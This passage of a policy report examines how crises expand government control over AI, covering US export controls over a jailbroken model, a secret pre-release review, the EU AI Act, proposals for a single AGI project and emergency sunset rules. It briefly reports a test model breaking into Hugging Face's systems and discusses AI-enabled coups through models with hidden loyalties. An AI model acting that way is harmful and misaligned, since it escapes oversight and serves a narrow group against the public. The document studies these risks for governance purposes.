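Withdrawing an order before a court rules on it can therefore protect a doubtful power. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon took more than six months to produce an appeals court ruling, while the company negotiated an end to the export controls in 18 days. A company that loses sales every day has a strong reason to accept conditions instead of waiting for a judge. If the next company also settles, the government can keep using a legal theory that no court has approved.

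### A voluntary review that is hard to refuse

OpenAI was the next company to hold back a model. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to the limits but did not want them to become normal practice in the long run. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had permitted a broad launch. The government did not need an order to obtain the delay, which lasted about two weeks.

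By early August officials had reportedly finished the review framework that Trump had requested, but the White House decided not to publish it. Three people described parts of it to Axios, and The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarizes what they said. The framework reportedly covers powerful models that a company keeps on its own servers and exempts open-source models, which anyone can download. It also limits use of a new model by the developer's own staff during a 30-day review. These details come from unnamed people, so they are less certain than the text of the executive order.

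Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. The president now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. Conner thinks the export controls on Anthropic turned a request for cooperation into an implied threat against every other developer. His think tank leans left and often criticizes Trump, but he concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

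People on the right have reached similar conclusions. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation called the order a de facto involuntary preapproval system and saw the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

A voluntary request can work like a licence even if the government rarely punishes companies that refuse, as long as they believe it might. Suppose cooperation delays a launch by 12 days. Refusal avoids the delay but risks an order that would cost the company 100 days' worth of sales, including sales lost because customers leave. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the chance of such an order is below 12%. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, likewise suspects that developers have calculated that resistance would cost more than compliance.

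Still, a developer that ignores a real licensing law breaks the law, and nobody has identified a law that a developer would break by refusing this review. The Congressional Research Service says the order stops short of formal licensing, and worries that major developers might decline to take part. The disagreement would be easier to resolve if a company released a model over the government's objections and went unpunished. The June case is the closest example so far, and it supports Conner, because officials say they acted after Anthropic refused to withdraw a model it had already released.

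Trump ordered the review ten days before the Commerce Department sent its letter, so he would have wanted one anyway, which makes it harder to attribute the review system to the June emergency. The letter probably made companies more afraid of the consequences of refusing. The ratchet, if there is one, would be only the extra compliance that comes from that fear.

Keeping the review framework secret makes this harder to check and gives some companies an advantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. An exemption for open-source models would soften that complaint, but developers can't rely on an exemption they aren't allowed to read.

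De Mooy accepts that some review before release is reasonable but argues that the rules need not be secret. For decades the government published the thresholds for controlling encryption, such as key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could likewise tell developers which abilities trigger a review. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, complained that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

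### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In late July, Trump said he was considering tighter controls on AI but warned against falling behind China (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). OpenAI had just disclosed that, during a test, one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. This was more serious than the weakness in Fable 5, yet the government did not respond with an order like the one it had sent Anthropic. If danger alone drove the ratchet, the government would have taken stronger measures in July than in June.

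Instead, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, although Trump has called it "morally binding".

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to follow it up, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He may let the companies set up their own body to write safety and security standards, according to Daws' *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026).

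The Force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). This gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. The deadline is for producing a plan and is not a sunset clause. At its first meeting, the Force discussed no new laws or rules but commissioned a report on AI risks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

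One of the Force's vice chairs, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting. Within weeks, a voluntary accord had led to a reporting demand similar in purpose to the one Trump revoked in 2025, but with a less clear legal basis.

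When asked in an interview published on 19 October, Michael said export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited the June case as proof that the government would act, and said Anthropic had been under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back a jailbroken model. He also mentioned past limits on exporting encryption, and enforcement by the Justice Department.

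Michael's statement is the best evidence so far that the June order had a lasting effect. The controls had been gone for more than three months, but an official could still use them to pressure companies they had never covered. In the return condition, this raises B, the value of keeping the power, because a credible threat requires almost nothing from the government. But the statement is only a threat, and a remark in an interview does not bind the rest of the administration.

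The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that nobody has defined what counts as failing to cooperate. Companies have accepted more and more commitments, while the government has published no threshold for acting against them and no procedure for appeal. The article warns that a president could punish a company for producing a model he considers "too woke". The criticism fairly describes the June process, but Cato goes too far in saying that companies cannot turn to the courts. Legion LegalTech sued within eleven days of the export order, and Anthropic won one of its two cases against the Pentagon. In practice, though, lawsuits are slow, and a company may need the government's goodwill for its next release.

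More officials now also have a stake in these powers. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates investigations, recommends enforcement priorities and works with the White House group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Such bodies can start advocating for the powers they administer, as the staff of the War Industries Board did after the First World War. They can also disappear when a president loses interest, and a few weeks is too short a time to see either outcome.

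Michael said on 4 November that the Force would publish all the laws and regulations that apply to AI companies "in the next week or two". A public list would address part of Cato's complaint. He also gave a political reason for publishing it, in which executive discretion is partly a way to keep Congress from deciding. Without a framework that the public trusted, he said in The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could kill the industry.

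The midterm elections that month gave Democrats at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. The new Congress could investigate the June order or try to restrict the president's powers, but Trump could veto any such restriction, and Democrats would need Republican votes in both houses to override him. The administration can still issue similar orders in the meantime.

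Apart from Biden's order, these American actions span less than a year, and the danger that prompted them has not passed. They are in the expansion stage of Higgs's model, or perhaps the maturity stage, so they cannot yet show whether retrenchment will be incomplete. Government involvement in AI was likely to grow even without a crisis, because the technology was becoming more important to the economy and the armed forces. A fair test in 2030 would therefore compare the government's powers with that rising trend, not with the near absence of federal rules in 2025.

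### Powers that need no emergency

The European Union instead wrote its powers into law beforehand. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

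On paper, this power is stronger than any the United States claimed in June, and it has no expiry date. But it is not left over from a crisis. The European Parliament and the member states debated it in public and adopted it through the ordinary procedure, and developers had two years to prepare for enforcement. The Commission can use it without declaring or finding an emergency, so it has no reason to prolong one.

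A developer can also read what the Commission may ask for and challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. Anthropic had no published standard and little time on 12 June. The European arrangement may still be worse for someone who wants less government, because the power is permanent from the start. It has an advantage for collective control, because legislators chose the power and outsiders can see its limits. But the Commission has had the power for only a few months, and nobody knows whether it would stay within those limits during a serious AI incident.

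Some American politicians also want to legislate in advance. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom of California published recommendations that would let the state cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors and, in an emergency, order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Members of both parties in Congress have proposed mandatory audits and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but Tam reported in late November in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none of these proposals had become law.

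## Could mobilizing against an AI crisis concentrate control over AI?

Mobilizing against an AI crisis could concentrate control over AI, but some measures would do so far more than others. Giving an official the power to run a model would concentrate more control than giving them only the power to stop it, because whoever runs the model can use all its capabilities.

Suppose runaway AI agents shut down a regional power grid for two weeks, and engineers can't rule out a repeat. A government under pressure to act could respond in four ways, alone or together.

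| Response | Who gains the power to decide | Who loses a say | What could remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order a halt or recall | The official who signs the order and grants exemptions | The developer and its customers | A legal precedent, and monitoring of large computing centres |
| License access | The agency that approves models or users | Users it turns away, and developers who want to release a model without approval | The agency, its staff and a favoured group of companies |
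| Direct what companies build | Officials who set priorities for contracts and chips | Shareholders, other customers and engineers who object | Long contracts, secret facilities and military dependence |
| Take over development | The head of the project and whoever appoints that person | Rival developers and most outside users | The models themselves |

A halt that applied to everyone would concentrate control the least, because nobody could use the halted model. But governments tend to make exceptions. In June 2026 the US government let approved American organizations resume using Mythos 5 while Fable 5 was still offline everywhere. An official who grants exemptions decides who has the strongest AI while everyone else waits. To enforce a long halt, officials would also need to know where developers keep large numbers of chips and what they run on them. A government could use that information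 for other purposes after the halt ended.

Licensing can be weak or strong. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposed framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release one anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff to keep up. Suppose developers finish 20 models a year and CAISI can test 12. Under the proposed rule, developers could release the other 8 without a completed test. If they instead had to wait for approval, the staff shortage would hold up 8 models, and officials would choose which ones.

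A licence can also spread control more widely, because a developer then needs an agency's agreement to release a model, rather than deciding alone. The public loses this benefit if officials trade their approval for something unrelated to safety, such as a company's help with military work.

A government that directs what companies build could come close to taking them over. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers how a president might use the Defense Production Act to control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. If he sent most of the advanced chips to a government project, private companies would still belong to their shareholders but could not train frontier models. No president has used the Act this way, and judges might reject such a reading, as the Supreme Court did with the emergency tariffs.

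### Control without ownership

"Soft" nationalization means state control of a company without ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that it is already under way in the United States and is likely to advance in stages. Officials first get information through reporting rules and model tests. Then they gain a say over training runs, releases and users. After that, they draw companies into classified work and give them priority for chips and electricity. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

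The article names four events that could speed up the process: a model crossing a widely recognized danger threshold, regulators learning too late about a major training run, the armed forces coming to depend on frontier models, or a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

The June dispute over Fable 5 fits this account because nobody had settled in advance who could decide whether a model was safe to release. Cloud providers, developers, intelligence agencies and White House officials seem to have improvised. The Cairo Review predicts that such confusion will create pressure for new powers and will advance soft nationalization more through responses to particular crises than through legislation.

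But governments don't always move from one stage to the next. President Biden's reporting rule belonged to the information stage, and his successor abolished it after 15 months. The article also recognizes that going too far could hurt the government. Customers who fear that Washington will cut off an American model may switch to open-source ones, particularly Chinese ones. Officials would then have more control over a smaller share of the world's AI.

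Ownership is a poor measure of how much control a government has gained over AI companies. The Chinese government has more ways than the American one to compel its companies, including data rules, model registration and control over computing resources. The Cairo Review argues that this gives Beijing less reason to seize a company outright. A seizure could also drive away the engineers and slow the work that made the company valuable. An American president who could already get what he wanted through contracts and licences might likewise never bother with ownership.

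### One project or several?

The strongest form of public control would put the most advanced AI work into one government-run project. Forethought, a research organization, examines this option in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The paper identifies three ways a single project would concentrate power.

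- It would have no Western rivals. It would gather more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose its mistakes.
- It would have less reason to sell its best systems. Companies that compete for customers have to offer them good products at reasonable prices, whereas a single project could keep its strongest model to itself.
- It would be closer to the government. A president has limited time and attention, so he could supervise one project more closely than five. The government and the project would become less independent of each other.

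Good design could reduce these effects. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid it from lobbying or investing in the media. But the government could change those rules later. Since a monopoly project wouldn't lose money to a rival by shutting out customers, only policy would protect their access. Forethought asks what would stop such a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

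The main argument for a single project is that competing companies rush. If one developer spends six months on safety tests and another doesn't, the first may lose customers. Merging the companies would remove much of this pressure, although teams inside the project might still compete. But regulation could also slow several companies at once, and rivals sometimes improve safety by examining each other's systems or trying to look more responsible.

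Fewer projects could also mean fewer chances of an accident. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23%, compared with 5% for a single project with the same risk. But the risks would not be independent, because the projects use similar methods and learn from each other's failures. And if the merged project moved faster or faced less outside criticism, its risk could rise above 5%.

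The effects on the race with China are harder to predict. Combining Western computing power could lengthen the American lead and give the project time to slow down at a dangerous point. It could also prompt China to centralize its own efforts and speed up. Bureaucracy might slow the American side, and leaders who had justified the project as a race against China might find it politically difficult to pause.

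The effect on security is similarly uncertain. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help to protect them, but spies would have a stronger reason to attack it. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralization is probably harmful overall because it concentrates power. It stresses that this is very uncertain, and that nobody should be confident that centralization would be good. The argument about power seems firmer than the arguments about racing and security, because a merger by definition reduces the number of independent developers, whatever China does.

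The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes government control more broadly. It argues that officials would choose which companies succeed, that companies would compete for political favour instead of customers, and that a government with a stake in AI companies could influence the answers people get from those companies' models. The last objection is the most relevant to collective control, since voters need information sources that the government does not run.

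The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, which shows that a small ownership right can be enough to change a business decision. R Street fears that officials with similar rights in an AI company would use them to influence its models' answers. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and Trump's officials have reportedly discussed shares or profit-sharing with OpenAI and Anthropic.

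R Street weakens its case by treating almost all of these arrangements as the same mistake. A government that holds non-voting shares and collects dividends has little say over what a model does, while a regulator that owns nothing can block its release. One of R Street's historical examples also counts against the ratchet. The economist Alfred Kahn concluded that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline fares and routes, served the airlines more than their passengers, and he helped President Jimmy Carter and Congress dismantle it. So public control of an industry can end even when the industry benefits from it, although the board had existed for about forty years by then.

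### An asset that helps its holder keep it

Most of what governments took over in earlier crises was of little use for staying in power. A wartime official who allocated steel could reward a friendly manufacturer, but controlling steel didn't help him read letters, persuade voters or arrest people. Advanced AI might help with all three. It could search millions of messages for signs of opposition, write a different argument for each voter, and eventually control drones or other machines that enforce orders.

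Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. If AI systems could do that work, a small group could seize power without the help of soldiers or officials.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways AI could help a person or small group seize power. A leader could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside a developer could train a model with a secret loyalty that later versions inherit. Or a small group could have exclusive access to systems that plan, persuade or hack much better than anyone else's. Forethought argues that a single AI project would make the last two easier, because no rival would have similar systems and fewer outside experts would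 be able to detect a hidden loyalty.

South Korea's martial law ended within hours partly because some of the security forces hesitated. Machines guarding the parliament building in their place would have held back only if their designers had built them to.

Repression usually makes a leader less well informed, because people stop telling him what they think. This may be why Indira Gandhi called an election during India's emergency and lost it. AI surveillance might let a leader silence his critics and still know how many he had, so he would be less likely to call an election he would lose.

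In the return condition, AI would therefore raise B, the value of keeping the power, and lower p, the chance of a penalty. If keeping a power is worth 10 to its holder and the chance of a penalty is one in two, he will return it if the penalty is above 20. If AI doubles the value to 20 and helps him reduce the chance to one in eight, the penalty must exceed 160. No earlier crisis power in the American or British cases combined the two effects this strongly, though secret police and censors have long had similar effects in autocracies.

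This argument is a forecast, and it assumes capabilities that AI may not have when a crisis comes. Courts, journalists and opposition parties could also use AI to watch the government. That defence works only if their systems are about as good as the government's, so the argument depends heavily on exclusive access.

Developers can also train AI systems to refuse some uses, such as those in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A model trained this way could refuse an order even if every human in the chain of command agreed to it. But developers can also retrain the model to obey, and a government that directed development could have them do so. The power to change a model's refusals is therefore more dangerous than the power to stop its release, and officials might get it through an ordinary contract.

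### If the government does nothing

If a government declines to act, control over AI stays with a few private companies, which decide what to build, how to test it and when to release it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), describes a large gap between these companies and regulators. It says the £100 million that Britain committed over two years to its AI Safety Institute in 2023 is less than the major developers spend in a week. Regulators also rely mostly on what developers choose to tell them.

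Exclusive access carries the same dangers when a company has it. An executive could order a secret loyalty as easily as a minister could, and fewer outsiders would have a legal right to look for it. Citizens can vote out a government, sue it and demand its records. They can stop buying a company's products, but this gives them little control if its main customers are other businesses. Its shareholders may also prefer speed to caution.

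OpenAI accepts part of this case. In a blueprint for federal rules, it argues that democratic processes should set the pace of AI, rather than any single company or interest group. The company has an interest in rules it can accept, and such a general statement commits it to little, but the principle is hard to dispute. A private monopoly on advanced AI would be a more extreme concentration of control than a public agency that answers to a legislature and the courts.

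However, state control is more accountable only if those checks operate. An official who imposes export controls by secret letter, as in June, answers to voters only in that they might eventually replace the president. A licensing agency with published standards and an appeals process could be more accountable than either a company or that official. The important comparison for collective control is therefore between particular arrangements, since "the state" includes both the official and the agency.

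A crisis might also lead governments to cooperate where they now refuse to. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that calls for foresight have failed because the United States and China each want an advantage, smaller countries want access, and companies resist costly rules. A visible disaster could change those calculations. The 1986 Chernobyl accident led to international agreements on nuclear safety, and the 2007–2008 financial crisis led to new rules for banks and the creation of the Financial Stability Board.

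They identify four conditions for a crisis to have this effect. People must see it as a shared danger rather than one company's failure. Someone must have authority that others accept as legitimate. Governments must already have channels for coordinating, and the main actors must have compatible incentives. With AI, companies hold most of the relevant data, so governments would need their help even to establish what had happened.

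These examples do not show how often crises produce cooperation, because Wilkinson and colleagues looked mainly for crises that offered lessons about it. They recognize that crises have not reliably led to good governance and include COVID-19 as a cautionary example. They also observe that authority "tends to concentrate temporarily" in a crisis, whereas Higgs's thesis concerns cases where the concentration lasts.

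The opportunity they describe is temporary, since attention moves on and old interests return. An international agreement needs several governments to keep cooperating after the fear has faded, but a domestic power can stay in force if nobody repeals it. A crisis could therefore leave behind stronger national control and little international coordination beyond a few meetings.

Simulation games give some idea of how this might play out. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which players act as leaders of governments and AI companies. International agreements came up repeatedly in the games, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Unexpected crises could also change the course of AI development dramatically. The players did not answer to real voters, shareholders or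 soldiers, and the game's designers decided which actions were available. The results are therefore more useful for finding problems with a plan than for estimating how real leaders would behave.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a more direct way to share control, in which several governments develop AGI together. If each government had a veto over important decisions, the project would need more people's agreement than a national one. It would also be slower, and the governments inside it might still shut out everyone else.

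### Who would hold the brake?

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reported. Automated AI development is the use of AI systems to build their successors. The statement later passed 1,300 signatures, according to the think tank IFP.

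The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz emphasizes this distinction and supports the request. In this report's terms, the signatories wanted to create latent collective control. Fortune (2026) called the statement "slightly vague" and suggested that the signatories were being careful because the government had just spent two months restricting frontier models with few rules. The statement does not settle who could use the new tools or who could tell those users to stop.

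Governments could limit officials' discretion by agreeing beforehand on when to intervene. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests that governments specify the level of automated research likely to create severe risks, and intervene only if companies exceed it. A fixed threshold would make it harder for an official to invent a reason to intervene. But someone would still have to measure how much research AI systems were doing, and the companies have most of that information.

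Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI's growing role in building new AI had drastically sped up progress since the summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of serious failure, if developers used it to make their models safer.

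Amodei's plan had three steps, and each would put different people in charge.

1. Developers would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The evaluators could report a broken promise, but the company would still decide whether to stop.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The companies would share the brake with each other, and perhaps with governments.
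3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The brake would then depend on agreement between countries that don't trust each other.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. In November, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators were not getting the full access the companies had promised, partly because developers wanted to protect their intellectual property. Partial access makes evaluators a weaker check, and even with full access they would have no authority to stop the work.

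Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, because such agreements can raise prices and keep out newcomers. An agreement to slow AI could do both, even if everyone who signed it was worried about safety. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that companies should still set standards together voluntarily, because laws take too long. His point about speed is fair, but voluntary standards would let the largest developers write rules for everyone else with no public vote.

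Amodei gave the government a larger role in other proposals. In June he called for mandatory tests of models that might help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control or automate research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. He still described stopping AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. His proposals are therefore closer to licensing than to a halt, and a regulator enforcing the speed limits would have to decide what counted as too fast.

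Any such limit could widen the gap between AI developers and the public if it delays releases without slowing research. Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Suppose a developer normally releases each model three months after finishing it. If a rule extends that to nine months while research continues, the developer's staff, and any officials they work with, will stay nine months ahead of everyone else instead of three.

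Slowing a model's release can concentrate control while appearing to restrain the companies, because the developer can still use the model internally. Slowing training doesn't have this effect, because it also delays the developer's access to the stronger model. Slowing release may still be right when a model could help outsiders attack a power grid, but it makes the public more dependent on the insiders who already have the model. The unpublished American review framework reportedly addresses part of this problem by limiting internal use for 30 days.

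The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the government slow AI companies directly. In *How to pace the US frontier*, its researchers claim that the US government could already require this with almost no preparation. They expect it to slow China as well, because the American models that Chinese developers could copy or steal would be less advanced. They describe their proposals, which took most of a week to produce, as unpolished. If they are right about the legal authority, a president already has the power to control the pace of American AI development and doesn't need an emergency to acquire it.

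*Early US policy priorities for AGI* distinguishes an American slowdown from an international agreement to slow down. An agreement would be harder to arrange and would require ways to check that nobody was secretly training a stronger model, such as tracking chips. But it would concentrate control less, because no single government could change the terms. An American president acting alone could decide when to start the slowdown, whom to exempt and when to end it.

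In September, President Trump, the person best placed to slow AI development, rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to protect American dominance. Concentrated control can be slower than broad agreement because one person's refusal is enough to prevent action, although it is often defended as faster. Someone who wants a slowdown could therefore favour wider control for practical reasons as well as democratic ones.

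### How far earlier crises are a guide

In earlier crises, governments were most likely to give up powers that burdened many people who could remove or overrule the holder. A recall of a popular model annoys millions of users, and the June controls lasted only 18 days. A classified government project would use chips and money that most people never notice, and contractors, officials and soldiers would defend it. If AI powers follow that pattern, the measure that concentrates control the most would also be the hardest to end.

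The comparison is weaker on how the crisis ends. Armies surrender and epidemics subside, but a dangerous AI capability does not go away once someone knows how to build it. As with the American nuclear arsenal, officials may have good reasons to keep their powers for decades if the danger continues, and an observer could not easily tell legitimate caution from a ratchet.

AI also differs from steel and soldiers because people can copy it. If a government seized the best model, other developers might match it a year later, so the government's advantage would fade unless it kept improving the model. That would require the engineers' cooperation, which gives them some power to object or leave. The government could instead hold back its rivals by restricting their chips or banning large training runs, and the original takeover would then lead to further controls.

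The engineers' influence depends on how much of the work still needs them. If AI systems did most of the research, a project's leaders could replace staff who objected with more copies of a compliant model. A takeover might therefore be reversible if it happened while the project still needed hundreds of willing staff, but much harder to reverse if it happened a few years later.

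## What rules could make emergency power end, including over AI?

An emergency power is most likely to end if it lapses by default and its holder needs opponents' votes to renew it. No rule guarantees that it will end, because a government can break the rule or move the power into another law. Emergency powers over AI are harder to end, because many rules rely on somebody noticing that the crisis is over, and a dangerous AI capability can last indefinitely.

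### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic gave emergency power to a separate official for a fixed term, as the American law professor Bruce Ackerman recounts in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, who normally led the government, appoint a dictator. A consul could not choose himself and would be handing authority to somebody else, so he had good reason to refuse unless the danger was serious.

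A Roman dictator served for at most six months, and nobody could extend his term. He had vast military and police powers, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war. Rome had about ninety dictators over three hundred years. According to Ackerman, none stayed beyond six months, and none used his powers to name another dictator as he left.

The term limit was probably not the only reason early Roman dictators gave up power. Consuls served for only a year, so Roman politicians were used to leaving office, and a dictator who overstayed would have had to defy the Senate that paid for his army. In 82 BC, long after the last of these dictators, Sulla won a civil war and took the title with no time limit. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both men commanded soldiers who were more loyal to them than to the Senate, so they had little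 to fear from breaking the old rule.

Ackerman does not want modern countries to copy the Romans, because replacing an experienced elected leader during a crisis would be odd and possibly dangerous. But a government can keep its leader and still separate the person who declares an emergency from the person who gains power from it.

### What happened to the Patriot Act's sunset clauses

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new expiry date. One let investigators follow a suspect who kept changing phones, and the other let them demand business records. A 2004 provision about foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group came to share their deadlines. Congress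 extended all three several times.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the government was using the business-records provision to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. A federal appeals court held in May 2015 that the provision did not authorize this. All three provisions lapsed on 1 June. Congress restored them the next day in a law that also ended the bulk collection.

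They lapsed again in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on a new version, and Congress still had not restored them five years later. Investigators could still use them for cases they had already opened.

The 14 permanent provisions suggest that a sunset clause often only delays permanence. The other provisions show that it can also end a power, although that took more than 18 years and the final lapse was due in large part to deadlock. Legislators faced the same kind of deadline when they voted for renewal in 2011 and when they ended bulk collection in 2015. One large difference was that by 2015 the public knew how officials were using the power. A deadline forces a vote, but the vote is a weak check if most people do not know what is being renewed.

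In a post comparing emergency rules in several democracies, Johnson recommends sunset clauses but says they are no "silver bullet" without legislative oversight and judicial review. Johnson regards Germany as a partial success because its constitution recognizes four kinds of emergency, each with its own requirements. Ackerman is less impressed because Germany's "state of defence", which covers armed attack, can continue until both houses of parliament vote to end it, so the power stays in force if they do nothing.

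### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman's alternative is a "supermajoritarian escalator", under which each renewal needs more votes than the last. It works as follows.

1. The executive can act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, or two weeks if it is not.
2. A simple majority of legislators can then approve the emergency for two or three months.
3. The next two months require 60% of the votes.
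4. The two months after that require 70%.
5. Every further period of two months requires 80%.

Suppose the governing bloc has 65 seats in a chamber of 100, and the initial approval lasts two months. The bloc can win the first vote and the 60% vote on its own, but not the 70% vote, so the emergency ends about four months after the first vote. If the initial approval lasts three months, the emergency ends after about five.

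A smaller bloc needs opposition votes sooner. The US Senate that meets in January 2027 will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The table shows what a Republican president would need if all 100 senators voted and every Republican supported him. It leaves out the vice president's tie-breaking vote.

| Period | Votes needed | Democrats needed | Senators who could end the emergency |
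|---|---|---|---|
| First two or three months | 51 | 7 | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 | 16 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 | 26 | 31 |
| Each later two months | 80 | 36 | 21 |

Under current American law, 34 senators can keep an emergency in force by sustaining a president's veto, whereas Ackerman's escalator would let 21 senators end it after six or seven months. The 41 senators who supported Trump's border emergency in 2019 were enough to protect it, but they would have been 10 votes short of the simple majority that the escalator requires for initial approval.

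Ackerman gives several reasons for raising the threshold. A governing party can campaign as the country's protector during an emergency, so a simple majority may have an interest in prolonging one. A president who will need the opposition's votes later should also use the power more carefully at the start. And legislators who value civil liberties can vote for the emergency while the public is frightened, then oppose a later renewal without looking indifferent to the danger. The last reason fits the pandemic surveys by Alsan and colleagues, in which people became less willing to give up rights within about three months as their worry declined.

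The escalator also gives a president a stronger reason to hide embarrassing information, since he needs votes from people who are not loyal to him. Ackerman would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and those committees would get immediate access to all documents. They would report to the other legislators before each renewal, in secret if necessary. After the emergency, an inquiry with an opposition majority would have a year to publish its findings. Legislators would then be less likely to renew a power they were uninformed about, as many did with phone records in 2011.

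A government might try to escape the escalator by letting one emergency expire and declaring another the next day. Ackerman therefore lowers the threshold gradually, on the same timetable by which it rose. Taken literally, this rule would still let a bloc with 65% of the votes keep an emergency in force about half the time. After failing at 70%, the bloc would need only 60% two months later, so it could approve another two months, fail again and wait again. Ackerman also wants constitutions to limit what counts as an emergency, which would make repeated emergencies harder to justify, but the legislators who wanted the power would be interpreting the limit.

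The opposite risk is that a minority ends emergency powers the country still needs. In a polarized Senate, 21 members might refuse to renew them even if they were being used well, or demand something unrelated in return for their votes. Ackerman expects repeated attacks to produce large majorities. That seems plausible for bombings, which everyone can see, but less so for a threat that only a few experts can assess.

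### Hard limits in South Africa and Poland

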